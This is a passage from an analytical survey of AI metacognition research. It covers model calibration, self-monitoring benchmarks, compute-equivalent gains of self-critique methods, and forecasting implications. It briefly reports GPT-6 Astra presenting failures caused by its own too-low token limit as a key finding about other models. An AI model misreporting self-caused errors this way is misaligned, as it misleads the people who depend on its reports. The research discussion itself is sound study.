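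A model could also do well by passing on anything that looks difficult. Ackerman therefore controlled for visible cues, such as a question's subject and length, and measured the remaining correlation between getting a question right in the earlier test and choosing to answer it in the game. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, this correlation never exceeded 0.3, a weak correlation that accounts for about 9% of the remaining variation in a model's choices. But many of the correlations were statistically significant, and they were higher in more recent models, a trend that was significant on three of the four sets.

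This measure scores a model lower when its internal signal is poor, even if the model uses that signal well. For models whose token probabilities are available, Ackerman also correlated each choice with how evenly the model had spread its probability over the possible answers. That correlation reached nearly 0.5 and also rose in newer models. Since it doesn't depend on whether the model's answers were right, it is better evidence that newer models make more use of the signal they have.

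In the Second Chance Game, a model saw a question again, along with a message that its previous answer was wrong, and had to give a different one. It couldn't see the previous answer, so it had to predict what it would have said. As a baseline, Ackerman measured how often the model changed its answer after a neutral message that its response had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the effect was modest. For the GPT models, none of the other explanations Ackerman tested accounted for it.

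Training can also hide self-knowledge. Some models hardly ever delegated, even to a teammate that had always been right, and Ackerman suggests this is one reason for GPT-5's mediocre results. Models of similar ability also differed a lot. The trend is therefore good evidence that newer models have improved in some way, but it doesn't show that the extra compute caused the improvement.

### Predicting success at coding

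Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found much less improvement. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most discriminated better than chance. Within the Llama and GPT families, more capable models discriminated no better than less capable ones. More capable Claude models discriminated better and were less overconfident, but most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

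If discrimination stays flat while task skill rises, monitoring may be falling behind task skill, as in the M-ratio example. But the exact ratio doesn't apply to open-ended programming, and predicting success in advance is a different skill from judging a finished answer.

Barkan and colleagues then gave the models a financial reason to be careful. They offered each model nine jobs in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure, and showed it the result of every job it accepted. The model could complete half of the jobs, so accepting them all would earn nothing on average.

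In this game, poor calibration can cancel the benefit of good discrimination. Suppose a model can complete 70% of the jobs in the half it feels surest about and 30% of the rest. If it accepts only the first half, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per offer. If overconfidence leads it to accept everything, it earns nothing, although its confidence ranks the jobs just as well. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 greatly increased their profits during the game, mostly by accepting fewer jobs and only slightly by choosing better ones. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and earned approximately nothing.

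In Barkan and colleagues' study, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the failure was in monitoring. In Cao and colleagues' work on the metacognitive harness, by contrast, models had useful confidence signals but did not consistently think longer when confidence was low. A likely reason for the difference is that Barkan and colleagues explicitly asked for both an estimate and a decision. A model that acts sensibly on its doubts when asked may not do so while solving a problem.

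In Barkan and colleagues' last experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and estimated their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, was the only one to become much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

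Several Sonnet models discriminated between good and bad work much better when a prompt asked them to reflect after submitting it. They could evidently judge their work better than the estimates they gave while working suggested, which looks like a useful, unused ability that is easy to elicit.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) again found models overconfident overall, but here their confidence fell as they worked, by about the same amount on successes as on failures. The drop therefore gave no useful warning of failure, though it would look like healthy doubt to a user watching one task.

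Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning in the first two experiments, because otherwise a model could solve the task before estimating its chance of success. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now about a year old.

### Does scale improve evaluation but not control?

*MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their conclusions for good reasons, using 35 models and 130 cases from medicine, software and statistics, most of them deliberately ambiguous. Each model first analysed a case alone, then reviewed its own analysis using a checklist, and revised again after reading eight other models' opinions and a summary of the majority view.

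They concluded that larger models are better at *evaluation* (judging the quality of reasoning) but not at *control* (adjusting their own beliefs and strategy). Their published scores don't fit this conclusion well. Here are the four GPT models in the order the researchers used to show the effect of scale. GPT-5.4 is also from a newer generation.

| | Evaluation | Control | Reflective updating | Social robustness |
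|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 54.2 | 60.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 53.7 | 57.2 |

Evaluation scores rose by 21 points and control scores by 20. In Google's Gemma family, both scores rose steeply from the 4-billion-parameter model to the 27-billion-parameter model, then fell in a newer 31-billion-parameter model. Across all the models, one general factor explained 80% of the variation in the four ability scores, including these two, so the benchmark barely separates them.

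The last two columns better support the idea behind the headline. Other language models read each response and assign the evaluation and control scores. Reflective updating is scored entirely by fixed rules, such as whether a model changed its confidence by a reasonable amount, and social robustness is scored mostly by such rules. Neither of these two scores improves steadily across the GPT models. So scale may improve how well a model writes about its reasoning more than how well it revises its beliefs. This conclusion is tentative because 100 of the 130 cases have no single right answer, and the rules can't measure whether a revision brought the model closer to the truth.

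The researchers also compared their checklist with a plain request to review the analysis. The checklist asked for the model's least certain claim, the best argument against its most confident one, and any contradictions. Across five models, the checklist raised the average share of claims revised from 37% to 96%. The effect was largest for the small Qwen3-8B and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may mean that stronger models need less prompting. But a model that revises 96% of its claims isn't being selective, so the result shows that a prompt can easily trigger revision without showing that models can identify which claims need it.

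### When reasoning training hurts

A model that monitors itself well should say when a question has no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with false premises, missing information or unknown answers. Scaling helped little. Training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers.

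*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that the failure lies largely in control. Reasoning models detected internally that a problem had no solution, but still didn't state this in their answers.

An ordinary reward for right answers could easily cause this. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 2% chance of being right then earns 0.02 points on average, so training favours guessing over "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, answering beats "I don't know" on average only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1. Training with more compute on the first reward would strengthen guessing, but changing the reward could fix the problem without any increase in scale.

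Longer reasoning may also make self-assessment harder. According to Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning traces improved models' performance but made their confidence a less reliable sign of whether an answer was right. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model monitored itself better than the larger ones. Teaching small models to imitate large models' traces also weakened their monitoring. However, Sha and colleagues tested only digit-manipulation tasks.

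These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that probes detect correctness more easily in a model trained to write long traces, because probes measure information inside the network, while these studies measure what the model reports or does. Reasoning training may well strengthen the internal signal while making the model less likely to act on it. That would increase the model's unused ability, which is nearly the opposite of what people who want to wait for scaling would hope for.

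### The survey's verdict

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues concluded that existing work generally finds better metacognition in larger models, whether researchers measure discrimination, the M-ratio or awareness of internal states. They cite a study by Advani that suggests a threshold at about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Reasoning models below that size could find some of their errors when prompted to reflect, but introduced new ones in the process. Newer models also seem to have gained some abilities that older ones lacked. GPT-5 was about as good as people are at describing how it had weighed different factors in a decision, which GPT-4o could not do.

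They warn, however, that the data are limited. Most come from models below 9 billion parameters or from large commercial models of undisclosed size, with little in between. The studies also use different tasks, prompts and ways of measuring confidence, so a small model in one can't be compared with a large model in another. It is also unclear how post-training affects metacognition.

Later stages of training could explain much of the disagreement. Commercial models differ in training as well as size, and the steady improvement that Barkan and colleagues found only in Claude models seems more likely to come from one company's methods than from a general effect of compute. MetaLoop, a benchmark from the research-participant company Prolific, is consistent with this. It compared 12 leading models with 460 people and found that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability. Highly accurate models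 routinely approved their own errors, and only one model combined good calibration with sensible bets on its answers. People also had trouble acting on their judgements, mainly because they were too afraid of losses.

The evidence that monitoring improves with scale is therefore strongest for very small models, which lack some of these skills, and for raw measures that also rise with task skill. None of this evidence shows that monitoring improves as fast as ability in large models, and several results suggest that control can get worse. On this evidence, more compute alone probably won't solve the problem, though better training may.

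### The newest models at work

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Epoch AI has tested much newer ones on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met those standards. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's general capability index with similar scores, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks. On research tasks, models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

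A model that accepts its first attempt exercises little control. Favoring its own output is a monitoring problem, because a model with this bias won't reliably recognize a better draft when asked to compare it with its own.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an earlier round of the same test. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own set-up had caused them. As in the water problem, the strange result was itself a reason to go back and check an earlier step.

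Other evidence makes the newest models look like excellent researchers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The study compared the computing power that models and human experts needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

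This progress is real, but it looks much less sudden in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no change in trend. The two measures may differ because further gains in score need more and more compute. Suppose that going from 60 to 65 points takes twice the compute, while going from 80 to 85 takes eight times as much. A model that scores five points higher on the same budget then counts as twice as efficient in the lower range and eight times as efficient in the higher one. Steady gains in score could therefore produce a rapid rise in efficiency.

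TasteVal also tests self-monitoring differently from Epoch AI's tests. In TasteVal, the model gets a fixed problem, and a single experiment shows it whether an idea worked. In Epoch AI's tests, the model gets no score while it is working on a report or chart, so it has to notice for itself when a finding is really a fault in the set-up. Hong and colleagues likewise found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones that require judgement. A model can therefore become very good at choosing the next experiment while remaining poor at judging its own finished work.

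Judging research ideas without experimental results also remains hard for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. The exact figure is uncertain with so few pairs, but it is consistent with models' judgement having improved most where results quickly correct it.

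## How large the gains from targeted work are, measured in training compute

Researchers have built many methods for making a model check, doubt and correct its own work, and they usually report the benefit as percentage points on a test. Those figures can't be compared directly with scaling, because five points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Compute-equivalent gain instead expresses a method's benefit as the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. One well-documented method aimed at metacognition helped about as much as doubling training compute, while general reasoning training helped about as much as a tenfold increase. Both figures are rough, and part of each gain came from extra inference.

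### From points to compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as C′/C and calculate it in four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score without the method.
2. Measure the score of a model with the same training compute and the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that would bring a model to that second score without the method.
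4. Divide C′ by C.

The third step is hard, because nobody trains a series of large models just to find C′. One shortcut is to look for a small model with the method that beats a larger model without it. If the larger model took 20 times the compute to train, the gain is at least 20. The other shortcut assumes that scores rise in a straight line as compute multiplies. If each tenfold increase in compute adds *b* points, and the method adds *g* points, then

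C′/C = 10^(*g*/*b*)

Suppose a prompt raises a model's accuracy by 5.3 points on a test where tenfold training compute adds 6 points. The prompt gives the same gain as multiplying training compute by 10^(5.3/6), or about 7.6. If tenfold compute adds 12 points, the same prompt is equivalent to multiplying it by only about 2.8. All the slopes in this table (the points added by tenfold compute) are invented.

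| Points added by tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain of a 5.3-point improvement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 58 |
| 6 | 7.6 |
| 12 | 2.8 |
| 24 | 1.7 |

Halving the slope squares the estimated compute multiplier, so a modest error in the slope can change the estimate a lot. Uncertainty in the score also matters. If the slope is 6 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 5.3 points, give or take 2, could equal the gain from anywhere between 3.5 and 16 times the compute. On a 30-problem test such as AIME, a single problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

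Real benchmarks differ at least as much as the invented ones. Google made its Minerva models by fine-tuning an earlier model, PaLM, on carefully cleaned scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this fine-tuning improved results as much as multiplying training compute by 1,700 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the MATH figure to 1.2 million. They consider some of these numbers implausibly high, and warn that a huge figure may only mean that extra compute barely raised scores on that test.

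Compute-equivalent gains are particularly hard to interpret for metacognition. Kirichenko and colleagues found that scaling barely helped models decline unanswerable questions. When scaling helps so little, almost any method that worked would show an enormous compute-equivalent gain, and the number would mean very little.

### What cheap methods were worth in 2023

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to a range of prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning methods, using results from other people's papers. Most of these improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures date from the time of GPT-4, and many of the methods had nothing to do with metacognition. The methods described below are the most closely related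 to it.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off training cost | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason step by step | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches, rates its progress and reflects on failures | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Trained verifier picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
| Verifier learns from feedback on each step | about 8 | about 0.001% | no increase |

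The last row is the best evidence here about monitoring. Earlier verifiers learned only whether a solution's final answer was right, so they could learn to approve bad reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. For the newer verifier, people marked every step. Accuracy rose by 8 points with the same number of candidate answers. Under the old method, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the 8-point gain was equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the compute.

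The tiny training compute figure leaves out the work of the people who labelled 800,000 steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds per step. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't measure labour, so a method can appear to need almost no resources when it took months of expert work.

The other three rows all use much more inference. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025) uses a rough rule that 1,000 times the inference does as much as 100 times the training compute. By that rule, 10 times the inference is equivalent to 4.6 times the training compute, 80 times to 19, and 200 times to 34. The agent's "over 10" and the verifier's "over 26" are both below the gains that their extra inference might have produced anyway. Both figures are lower bounds, so the true gains could be larger, but they don't show that better monitoring added anything beyond the extra attempts.

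Step-by-step prompting shows how much a single estimate can depend on the models and benchmarks used. The figure of over 9 came from the PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training data for its size, which made scaling look less effective relative to the prompt. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful result. The new benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where this kind of prompt helps most.

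Researchers also tend to publish comparisons that make their methods look good, and the gains from several methods probably don't multiply when the methods are combined. So the survey is good evidence that methods that need little compute can matter a lot, but "over 5" is a poor estimate of the next method's gain.

### The gain from reasoning training

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the measure to OpenAI's o1 and similar models. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI models without reasoning training. For each reasoning model, it then found the compute at which the curve reached that model's score, and compared this with the compute used to train the model's likely predecessor.

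On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, o1 did about as well as GPT-4o would have with nine times the training compute. Across three science and maths benchmarks and models from two companies, estimates of this multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

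Users could switch off extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain from reasoning training could be separated from the gain from longer thinking. Epoch AI assumed the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training, and credited the two about equally. If the total gain is a factor of 10, an even split gives each a factor of about 3.2, since the two multiply. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain credited to training came from extra inference. Ord argues that reasoning training brought a small improvement at a fixed length, and that most of the benefit came from making much longer reasoning traces useful.

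If we classify gains by what developers changed, o1's gain came from a better general method. OpenAI changed the recipe, so the gain didn't come from scaling, though spending more compute on the new recipe afterwards does count as scaling. Nor was o1 targeted work on metacognition, because its purpose was to get more right answers and any better checking was a by-product. People who expect general training to supply metacognition can fairly point to o1, because its gain was larger than any that researchers have convincingly shown for a method aimed at self-monitoring.

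The appeal of targeted work depends partly on how much compute it takes to get the same gain by scaling reinforcement learning. From OpenAI's published charts, Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning compute gives the same benefit as three times the inference compute. By the earlier rule, that is also the benefit of about 2.2 times the pretraining compute. A metacognitive method that matches a doubling of pretraining compute would therefore match a much larger increase in reinforcement learning compute.

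The dollar value of a cleverer reward also depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does. Ord suggests that developers of early reasoning models might have spent an amount equal to 1% of the pretraining budget on reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase would then have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining budget, and using a cleverer reward instead would have saved about 8% of the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining budget, and the same reward would save 82%.

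The evidence for those exchange rates is thin. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, mainly objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and that a better algorithm can make reinforcement learning much more efficient. A commenter on Ord's post added that more training raises the level at which extra inference stops helping. An older model might therefore never match a newer one, however long it thinks, and an exchange rate is meaningless in that case. Epoch AI also accepts that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of inference.

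### Training a model to criticise its answers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Double-Checker*, taught open reasoning models to criticise an answer, decide whether it was right, and try again if it wasn't. Each revision starts from a short summary of the previous attempt rather than its full reasoning trace. The model stops when it judges its answer correct or reaches a limit, which was three revisions for the 7-billion-parameter model and one for the 32-billion-parameter model.

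The original models were first asked to criticise their own work. The smaller model gave informative criticism in 0% of cases and the larger one in 8.5%, and their scores rose by less than 2 points. Both models already wrote "wait" and reconsidered steps while reasoning, but that habit didn't give them the ability to review a finished answer.

The training set had 1,730 examples, compared with the 800,000 used to train the original models. Some examples showed ordinary solutions, and others paired an answer with a criticism of it and, if the answer was wrong, a corrected solution. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of each model on the same problems without the criticisms. Scores on the 2024 AIME were as follows:

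| | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| Same problems, no criticisms | 57.1% | 74.6% |
| Trained on criticisms, one pass | 57.3% | 77.7% |
| Trained on criticisms, with revisions | 66.4% | 79.8% |

On this test, the smaller model gained almost nothing until it used the extra rounds, which raised its average token use from 13,500 to 24,900, a factor of 1.8. The larger model scored 3.1 points more than its comparison copy in a single pass and gained another 2.1 points from revising, so it probably learned something that improved its first attempts.

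Because Xu and colleagues trained both sizes in the same way, their results allow a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. Without the criticisms, going from 7 to 32 billion parameters added 17.5 points. Learning from criticisms added 9.3 points to the smaller model. If training compute is proportional to model size, the method was worth

(32/7)^(9.3/17.5) ≈ 2.2

times the compute. The same calculation gives between 1.5 and 2.2 on the other four tests. It uses only two model sizes and assumes that both read the same amount of text in pretraining, but it interpolates between measured scores, which is safer than extending a line far beyond them.

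At inference, a model 2.2 times as large needs roughly 2.2 times the compute for each token, which is more than the 1.8 times that the revisions used. On these figures, criticism and revision improved the model with slightly less inference compute than scaling, and much less training compute.

The largest gain in points, on GPQA, is also the least trustworthy. The smaller model went from 20.7% to 44.4%, while its comparison copy reached 24.2%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the original model must often have failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because it ran out of space or used the wrong format. Fixing that may account for some of the improvement. The improvement did not come from using more tokens, because the model used fewer than the comparison copy even with two rounds of revision.

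The training examples came from much stronger models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, and the one writing the criticisms had access to whether each answer was right. A developer with a small model can use a stronger model's judgement to train it, but the developer of the world's best model has no stronger model to use. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about learning from a teacher model in general. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a model on its own attempts. *S²R* (2025) reports significant gains across seven maths benchmarks from using reinforcement learning to teach three base models to verify and correct their own answers.

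### Gains without a larger token bill

Socratic Self-Refine (*SSR*; Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a method that needs no training and tries to find the exact step where a solution goes wrong. One example gives *x* + *y* = 13 and *xy* = 24 and asks for the distance from (*x*, *y*) to the origin. A model writes the equation *x*² − 13*x* + 24 = 0 and factors it as (*x* − 3)(*x* − 8). The numbers 3 and 8 have the right product, 24, but they add up to 11 instead of 13.

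The method splits the solution into small questions with their answers, and the model then answers each question again several times, given the earlier steps. Most steps produce the same result every time, but the factorisation produces several different ones, so that step gets a low confidence score. The model takes the most common new answer to the weakest step and rewrites the solution around it. (The distance is 11, since *x*² + *y*² = 13² − 2 × 24 = 121, and no factorisation is needed.)

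Agreement among a model's answers is a useful form of monitoring when its errors vary from one attempt to the next. But like a majority vote, it fails when the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, because the model then becomes confident in the wrong answer.

Shi and colleagues report that their method raised GPT-5-mini's initial accuracy by about 68% relative to ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using a similar amount of compute. A gain of that size would raise a score of 20% to about 34%. The method also kept improving with more parallel attempts after ordinary reasoning had begun to level off. However, they ran the model in its low-reasoning mode, and a higher setting may produce part of the same gain. A comparison with that setting at equal compute would be more informative.

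Other methods try to save tokens. *Meta-R1* (2025) splits a system into an object level that reasons and a meta level that manages it, much as Nelson and Narens did for people. It reports scores up to 27.3% better than other methods, using 15.7% to 32.7% of the unmodified model's tokens. Ha, Pu and colleagues also train control separately from reasoning in *From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking*, because models often keep reasoning after they reach a confident conclusion. Zhang and colleagues' probes showed the same unnecessary reasoning.

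Meta-R1 saves enough tokens that a fixed token budget would cover three to six times as many questions. By Ord's rough rule, using the saved tokens for harder thinking instead would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 2.1 to 3.4. But that assumes the model can use the extra tokens well, and a model that has already reached its final answer may gain little from them.

| Method | Model | Reported gain | Inference compute |
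|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Checker with revisions | 7-billion-parameter model | 9.3 points over the comparison copy on AIME 2024 | up to 1.8 times |
| Double-Checker, one pass | 32-billion-parameter model | 3.1 points over the comparison copy on AIME 2024 | one attempt |
| Socratic Self-Refine | GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | about 68%, relative | comparable |
| Meta-R1 | Large reasoning models | up to 27.3% over other methods | 16% to 33% |
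| Metacognitive harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6 points | 2.7 times the cost |

The table doesn't support ranking the gains, because they were measured on different tests against different baselines, and two of them are best cases. It does show that some improvement is possible without more inference, as people who believe in unused skill would expect. The most capable model in the table, Sonnet 4.6, got its gain at 2.7 times the cost, and its harness hasn't shown a clear advantage over retrying at random.

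### Better monitoring that adds no points

Some rewards aim to make a model's confidence honest without making its answers better. A simple one is

reward = *r* − (*c* − *r*)²

where *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the confidence that the model states, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it says 60%, its average reward is 0.36. If it says 95%, its average reward falls to about 0.24. The best policy is always to state the true probability *p*, which earns *p*² on average, so the model also still gains by getting more answers right.

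*Verifying Meta-Awareness via Predictive Rewards in Reasoning Models*, an ICML 2026 paper, extends the idea to other kinds of self-knowledge. The model answers a question and also predicts its success rate, the length of its solution and the concepts it will use. It gets a reward for good predictions in addition to the usual reward for a correct answer. This provides training data for monitoring without human labelling, because the predictions can be checked against the model's own behaviour.

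Compute-equivalent gain can miss the benefit of such training entirely. Models A and B, the imaginary pair with useless and perfect discrimination, both got 60 of 100 questions right on a single attempt, so turning A into B has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, or no gain. With 40 retries each, B scores 80 and A scores 68. If tenfold compute adds 12 points, the same improvement in monitoring now has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

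The model's monitoring is the same in both calculations, but the second lets the model act on its confidence. Liu and colleagues list other aims of metacognitive methods, including fewer invented facts, resistance to persuasion and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. A maths score won't capture most of these aims, and targeted work may help most with them.

### How long the gains last

General progress soon overtakes an older model that uses a clever method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better data and algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. If the compute used for training also grows 4.1-fold a year, effective compute grows 41-fold. A method equivalent to 2.2 times the compute then puts a model log 2.2 / log 41 years ahead, or about two and a half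 months. A method equivalent to ten times the compute puts it about seven months ahead. If software progress is only 2-fold a year, these leads grow to about four and a half months and just over a year.

The estimate includes progress after pretraining, so some of that tenfold gain may come from better metacognition. The calculation also compares a new model without the method to an old model with it. A developer cares more about whether the method will help the new model too.

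The gains from a scaffold don't always carry over from one model to another, even between models of the same period. When METR changed its evaluation software, o3's time horizon on the old tasks got shorter, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's got longer. If the change had multiplied every model's time horizon by the same factor, both would have moved in the same direction.

The Double-Checker results provide a more direct test, though they compare model sizes rather than generations. If larger models learned the skill on their own, they should gain less from being taught it. This table compares each model with a copy trained on the same problems without criticisms. It leaves out GPQA because the smaller model's starting score there is suspicious.

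| Test | Gain, 7-billion | Gain, 32-billion | Share of errors removed, 7-billion | Share of errors removed, 32-billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 points | 5.2 points | 22% | 20% |
| AIME 2025 | 4.8 points | 8.2 points | 8% | 21% |
| MATH-500 | 2.2 points | 0.8 points | 20% | 13% |
| OlympiadBench | 3.4 points | 2.2 points | 8% | 6% |

The larger model gained fewer points on three of the four tests, but it also had fewer errors to fix. As a share of errors, the benefit held up fairly well, and the larger model used one round of revision instead of three. On this small sample, the training still helped a model more than four times the size.

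Evidence from other methods is mixed on whether larger models benefit more. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting often helped larger models more, and that small models struggled to learn to use tools. But in their second set of models, the benefit of step-by-step prompting didn't noticeably grow between 52 and 175 billion parameters on most tests. In each of two model families, cognitive tools helped the larger model more, but the comparison didn't hold the amount of inference fixed.

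The most careful study of how the stages of training interact uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games. They then taught the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move in its solution was right. Because each chess move can be checked exactly and the models are small enough to train many times, the researchers could vary pretraining and reinforcement learning separately, in 36 combinations.

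Models pretrained on more games started reinforcement learning at a higher level and gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text showed the same pattern.

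At this scale, pretraining and reinforcement learning are complements, because a better base model makes the later training more valuable. Shen and colleagues rewarded correct moves rather than good monitoring, so their study supports general training most directly. A targeted reward changes what the same training process rewards, and its value might well grow with pretraining too, but nobody has tested this in the chess models.

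When a method raises accuracy by using more tokens, falling prices shorten how long its advantage lasts. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million that December. The metacognitive harness raised the cost of a question from $0.29 to $0.78. At Epoch's estimated rates, a later model should match the harness's accuracy for $0.29 a question within five to seven months. The trend may overstate progress on real work, because small models that imitate larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

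The gain from a method can also disappear because models have learned the skill it was meant to prompt. People once had to ask a model to think step by step, but developers now train reasoning models to do so by default. The prompt adds much less to such a model, though the skill still produces gains. If a self-checking scaffold does nothing for next year's models, the skill may have failed to carry over, or developers may have built it in.

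## What unused reasoning skills would imply for forecasts, safety and alignment

If a prompt or a short round of fine-tuning could bring out unused reasoning skills, models could improve noticeably without a new large training run. Forecasters and people who base safety rules on training runs would have to allow for that improvement. Herd hopes the same skills would make models better aligned, meaning more reliable at acting as their developers and users intend.

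### A stock and a flow

An overhang is a stock of ability, and releasing it raises a model's level once. Scaling is a flow that keeps adding to the level. Suppose effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms and data) grows *G*-fold a year, and releasing the overhang is worth an *H*-fold increase. Every level of ability then arrives earlier by

log *H* / log *G* years

If both are 10, that is one year. The table shows effective compute in that case, with today's level set to 1.

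| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang stays unused | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Developers release it in the first year | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The second row stays one year ahead of the first. Its progress is a hundredfold in the first year and then drops back to tenfold a year, so a forecaster who saw only the first year might wrongly conclude that progress had sped up to a hundredfold a year.

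Real growth is probably faster than tenfold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress implies about 41-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold overhang would equal only about seven months of growth. A twofold overhang, which is closer to what methods aimed at metacognition have achieved so far, would equal just over two months.

New models may also bring new unused skills. Davidson and colleagues suspected that some enhancements, such as taking a majority vote over many answers, were "one time gains" with little room for improvement. Others, such as step-by-step prompting and software agents, kept getting better as researchers built on earlier versions. If each new generation of models has the same amount of unused skill, the lead from releasing it stays constant. But if the amount of unused skill doubles every year while scaling brings a tenfold gain, models with their skills fully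 released improve 20-fold a year, so the overhang raises the growth rate.

An overhang can even mean that forecasts should be later. Past trends already include the gains from whatever unused skill developers have managed to release. If those gains accounted for a factor of two in each year's tenfold growth, then once the unused skill runs out, growth falls to fivefold a year and a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years instead of three. Adding a large overhang to a trend line may therefore count the same gains twice.

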